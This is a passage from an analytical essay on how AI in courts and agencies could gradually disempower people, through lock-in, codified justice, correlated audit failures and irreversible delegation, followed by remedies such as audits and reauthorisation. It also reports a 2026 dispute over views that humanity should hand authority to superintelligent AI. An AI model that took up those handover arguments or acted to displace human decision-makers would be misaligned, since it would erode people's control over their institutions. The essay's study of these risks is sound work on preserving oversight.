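AI may change what people want from courts. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) distinguishes two ideals. Under "equitable justice", a judge uses discretion and moral judgment to fit the decision to the case. "Codified justice" puts standardisation above discretion. Codified justice is older than AI, and two of the paper's examples, mentioned in a review in the online law journal Jotwell, are the federal sentencing guidelines and the tables officials use to award disability benefits.

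Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to favour codified justice, largely because it is cheap. Companies can promise courts faster, cheaper and apparently impartial decisions. As courts adopt AI, lawyers and the public may come to value consistency more and mercy less, which would make further automation more attractive.

In *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, Cohen (2021) argues that information technology is changing legal institutions in the same way it changed businesses. When food companies gained the information systems to manage production over long distances, they switched to processed, packaged goods that suited self-service supermarkets, rather than just delivering the same food efficiently. In law, for example, the parties to very large lawsuits now produce and manage settlements "only nominally under supervision by courts".

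If Re and Solow-Niederman are right, a legislature might one day ratify automated decisions because voters sincerely prefer them. This could still count as a loss of control, because voters would have formed that preference after automation had changed the institution. The argument that case-by-case reasoning is expensive fits current AI less well than it fitted the software of 2019, since a language model can discuss each person's circumstances at length for very little money. However, if one model writes thousands of individual judgments, they may all share its tendencies.

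### Legal lock-in

Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, explains another way reversal could become difficult. Anyone who turns a legal rule into software has to choose among many readings of it. In an experiment she cites, programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of about 498 tickets, while those written to follow its intent issued an average of 1.5 for the same driving.

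Once an agency has installed such choices, bureaucratic habit and lobbying can make them as hard to change as old statutes. The choices are also harder to see than statutes, so fewer people think to challenge them.

Human judges update the law as they absorb new attitudes and as younger judges replace older ones. Software trained on past decisions keeps reflecting older attitudes unless someone retrains it. Crootof doubts that letting judges override the software would fix this, because designers intend overrides for exceptional cases. Once attitudes change, the software would routinely produce results that people now consider unfair, and judges would have to override it constantly. They might also have lost the habit of questioning it, especially if they attract more criticism for departing from its recommendations than for following them. Van Grunsven (2026) makes a related argument in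 *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*.

Crootof accepts that lock-in can be useful when a society wants to protect a rule from erosion. Code also isn't always hard to change. ICE removed the release recommendation from its detention software with a simple edit and could restore it just as easily. Policy rather than technology seems to have kept the practice in place. Crootof's view that AI cannot weigh the circumstances of a case has become outdated since 2019, but her argument about lock-in does not depend on it.

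### What is different about AI

In most of the historical cases, power passed from one group of people to another, such as from jurors to prosecutors or from Dutch caseworkers to software designers. The new decision-makers could still refuse to cooperate, testify about what they had done, or support a reform. During Robodebt, for example, tribunal members set debts aside, and officials later had to testify to the Royal Commission.

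AI could replace an institution's participants, including those who would have objected. Kulveit and colleagues stress that earlier systems always relied on people who could refuse an order. No historical case shows what happens to an institution without such people, so the step from lost decisions to lost control (step 6) has the least evidence.

AI could also change institutions faster than in these historical cases. Guilty pleas in Middlesex took about thirty years to rise from a small share of cases to the great majority, and the Dutch office took more than fifteen to reduce its officials to pressing a button. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, reported in September that Anthropic's AI model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. AI research is unusually easy to automate, because Anthropic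 needs nobody's permission and its staff know the tools well. A court would presumably take longer, but even a change several times slower than Anthropic's could be complete before an official inquiry had published its report.

The third difference is that AI could enter many institutions at once. When Australia's Ombudsman failed to stop Robodebt, other bodies were looking at it independently. Suppose three bodies check an agency, and each misses 30 percent of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three rely on the same AI model and miss the same faults, the figure is 30 percent, and adding a fourth body that uses the model does not lower it.

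The historical record may be too reassuring about AI, because the lawsuits, inquiries and repeals in it all depended on people who understood the institution and still had some power over it.

The historical evidence could also overstate how hard it would be to notice and reverse changes made by AI. Guilty pleas spread so slowly that each new generation of lawyers could take the existing practice for granted, whereas people may notice a change that happens within a year. A government may find it easier to switch off one company's software than to change the habits of thousands of prosecutors. AI systems can also keep far better records than the Middlesex clerks did, but someone has to require those records and read them.

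### Objections

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. Real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–12, and rural rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike for rules protecting its members from AI.

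Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than earlier displaced workers. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to take different paths because their institutions differ. He suggests that people might react to the prospect of superintelligent AI strongly enough to redirect the technology before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

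The cases in which approval rules held are evidence for his view. Unions of pilots and rail workers defended the crew rules, and Massachusetts legislators repeatedly restricted bargains over liquor charges. The public is also starting to hear about the risk of gradual disempowerment. CBS News covered it in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, though the title suggests that most viewers did not yet know about it.

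Jedlička himself concedes much of the best reply to his argument. He grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he warns against survivorship bias, which here means judging the odds only from the societies that came through. He also accepts that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before any sudden unrest. People also resist losing their jobs more readily than handing over their judgment. Doctors or judges who keep their posts, pay and authority to sign while software does the thinking have much less reason to strike. Resistance might protect their jobs without preventing their decisions from becoming theirs in name only.

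A second objection is that delegation is often beneficial and people choose it. Expert systems improved some Dutch administrative decisions, and AI helped law students catch defective debt claims. The Nation reported that "AI-judged" cases in Beijing take an average of 40 days and that litigants accept 98 percent of the rulings without appeal. The label "AI-judged" is doubtful because Chinese policy reserves decisions for judges. A ruling can also be wrong even if nobody appeals. Still, someone waiting for a payment has good reason to want a decision that quickly.

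The reply is that individual choices do not amount to a choice about the whole institution. A defendant who accepts a plea bargain chooses for himself, but nobody asked the public whether to give up most jury trials. Still, people can delegate decisions without losing control, as long as they can take those decisions back. This objection therefore defeats any argument based only on how many decisions AI makes, but it does not answer the worry about irreversible delegation.

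Others doubt that people had much control to begin with. Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if he wanted to be provocative he could say humanity lost control of technology 50,000 years ago. The legal evidence gives this view some support. Some American courts decided debt cases without a judge, and defendants in eighteenth-century London could face death after a trial of less than an hour. Comparing AI with a judge who carefully reads every page makes the existing system look better than it is.

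But even weak control made a difference. Massachusetts legislators almost eliminated one kind of liquor bargain within a year, and two Australian women forced their government to concede that Robodebt's method was inadequate. The objection also doesn't help the case for approval rules, because if those rules failed to keep people in charge of simpler institutions, they are unlikely to do better by themselves once AI is involved.

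### The November 2026 dispute over "handover"

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Ball had raised the subject the month before in a Harvard lecture, which he adapted as the essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He urged his audience to reject the industry's widespread belief that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), people in the industry share this belief because they think the change is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a developer at a large AI company who thought rule by a benevolent AI was much better than everyone dying, though not the outcome they preferred.

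*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also cited Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had said in February that society would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

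Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei responded the same day, telling Axios it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He accused rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

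Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubted the denial, citing Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with what Amodei has long said in public.

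Amodei distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction works for a single task, but much of government consists of tasks. Assessing a student's grant is one of them, and an AI that assessed every student's grant would be doing part of the work of running a country. Amodei recognises a similar problem in AI research, where he wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps build its successors, because their abilities might otherwise grow faster than people can control. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September.

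The dispute was mostly about what company leaders want, but plea bargaining replaced jury trials in Massachusetts without anyone having to want them to end. Altman made much the same point about AI in July 2025, when he warned that society might come to rely on systems it cannot understand and "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone meaning harm (Washington Times, 2025). Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies reject a handover but have no better plan, and the only acceptable alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. If he is right, the companies' opposition gives little assurance that a handover won't happen.

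### Remedies and the causes they address

Measuring change from a fixed starting point shows how much many small steps have added up to. Governments have tried to count such changes, but often started too late or stopped too soon. Massachusetts published separate figures for pleas and verdicts for ten years and then stopped. By the time the American crime surveys of the 1920s counted guilty pleas, many courts already depended on them.

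Mowshowitz says that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation Hobbhahn leads, wants the government to receive reports on how much of AI companies' research is automated. The figure of 26 percent for Anthropic is a start. Courts could publish how long judges spend on a file and how much of an AI draft they change. These figures would have no effect unless someone had to act when they passed a certain level.

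Audits of outcomes address decisions that people make only in name. Approving a tool beforehand, as the FDA and New York's courts do, cannot reveal whether people will stop thinking once they have it. Researchers' audits have already exposed the collapse in releases by ICE, defective debt judgments in Los Angeles and informal bargains in Germany. The ICE figures became public only after a lawsuit over the records, so audits should not depend on someone suing. An agency could also have a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer. If the two officials often disagreed, the agency would have reason to examine how the first one uses the software.

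Rights to contest a decision are common, and they help when the person affected knows about the mistake and wants to fix it. They did little against plea bargaining because both sides usually wanted the result. Under Robodebt, a successful appeal helped only the person who brought it. A stronger right would require a review of all similar cases after one successful challenge. The reviewer would also need to work without the AI system that made the original mistake, or at least not rely on it.

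Periodic reauthorisation addresses lock-in and late ratification. Crootof suggests required updates and planned obsolescence, with money set aside for both. She also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's proposal to replace AI judges every three years. Utah has adopted part of this idea by setting its acne-prescribing pilot to expire in October 2027. When permission to automate expires, supporters of automation have to make their case again. Letting a restriction expire can instead remove a safeguard, as happened in Massachusetts when a restriction on filing liquor cases lapsed for a time.

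Re and Solow-Niederman think the most promising response is a larger government role in the market for AI justice. Publicly supported systems could compete with private ones, which would give companies less power over what courts lock in. Courts in Shenzhen already run their own system, but public control of the software does not guarantee that judges will keep using their own judgment.

Reauthorisation will be a formality if nobody can do the work without the software. Crootof therefore wants systems that keep the human actively engaged. She cites evidence that airline pilots became worse at interpreting unusual data after autopilots were introduced. Occasional practice may not be enough to preserve a skill. The Polish colonoscopy doctors worked without AI on some days, but their detection rate still fell, for uncertain reasons.

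An agency could assign a random tenth of its cases to people working without AI. This would keep their skills in use, give auditors a comparison and show how many staff the agency would need if it had to switch the software off. None of the courts or agencies in the historical cases tried this, and it would lead to more errors if the software were more accurate than people. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases a year, and people get 5 percent wrong while the software gets 2 percent wrong. The 1,000 cases that people decide would contain 50 errors instead of 20. The agency could avoid some of the 30 extra errors by having the software check each decision after the official had recorded it.
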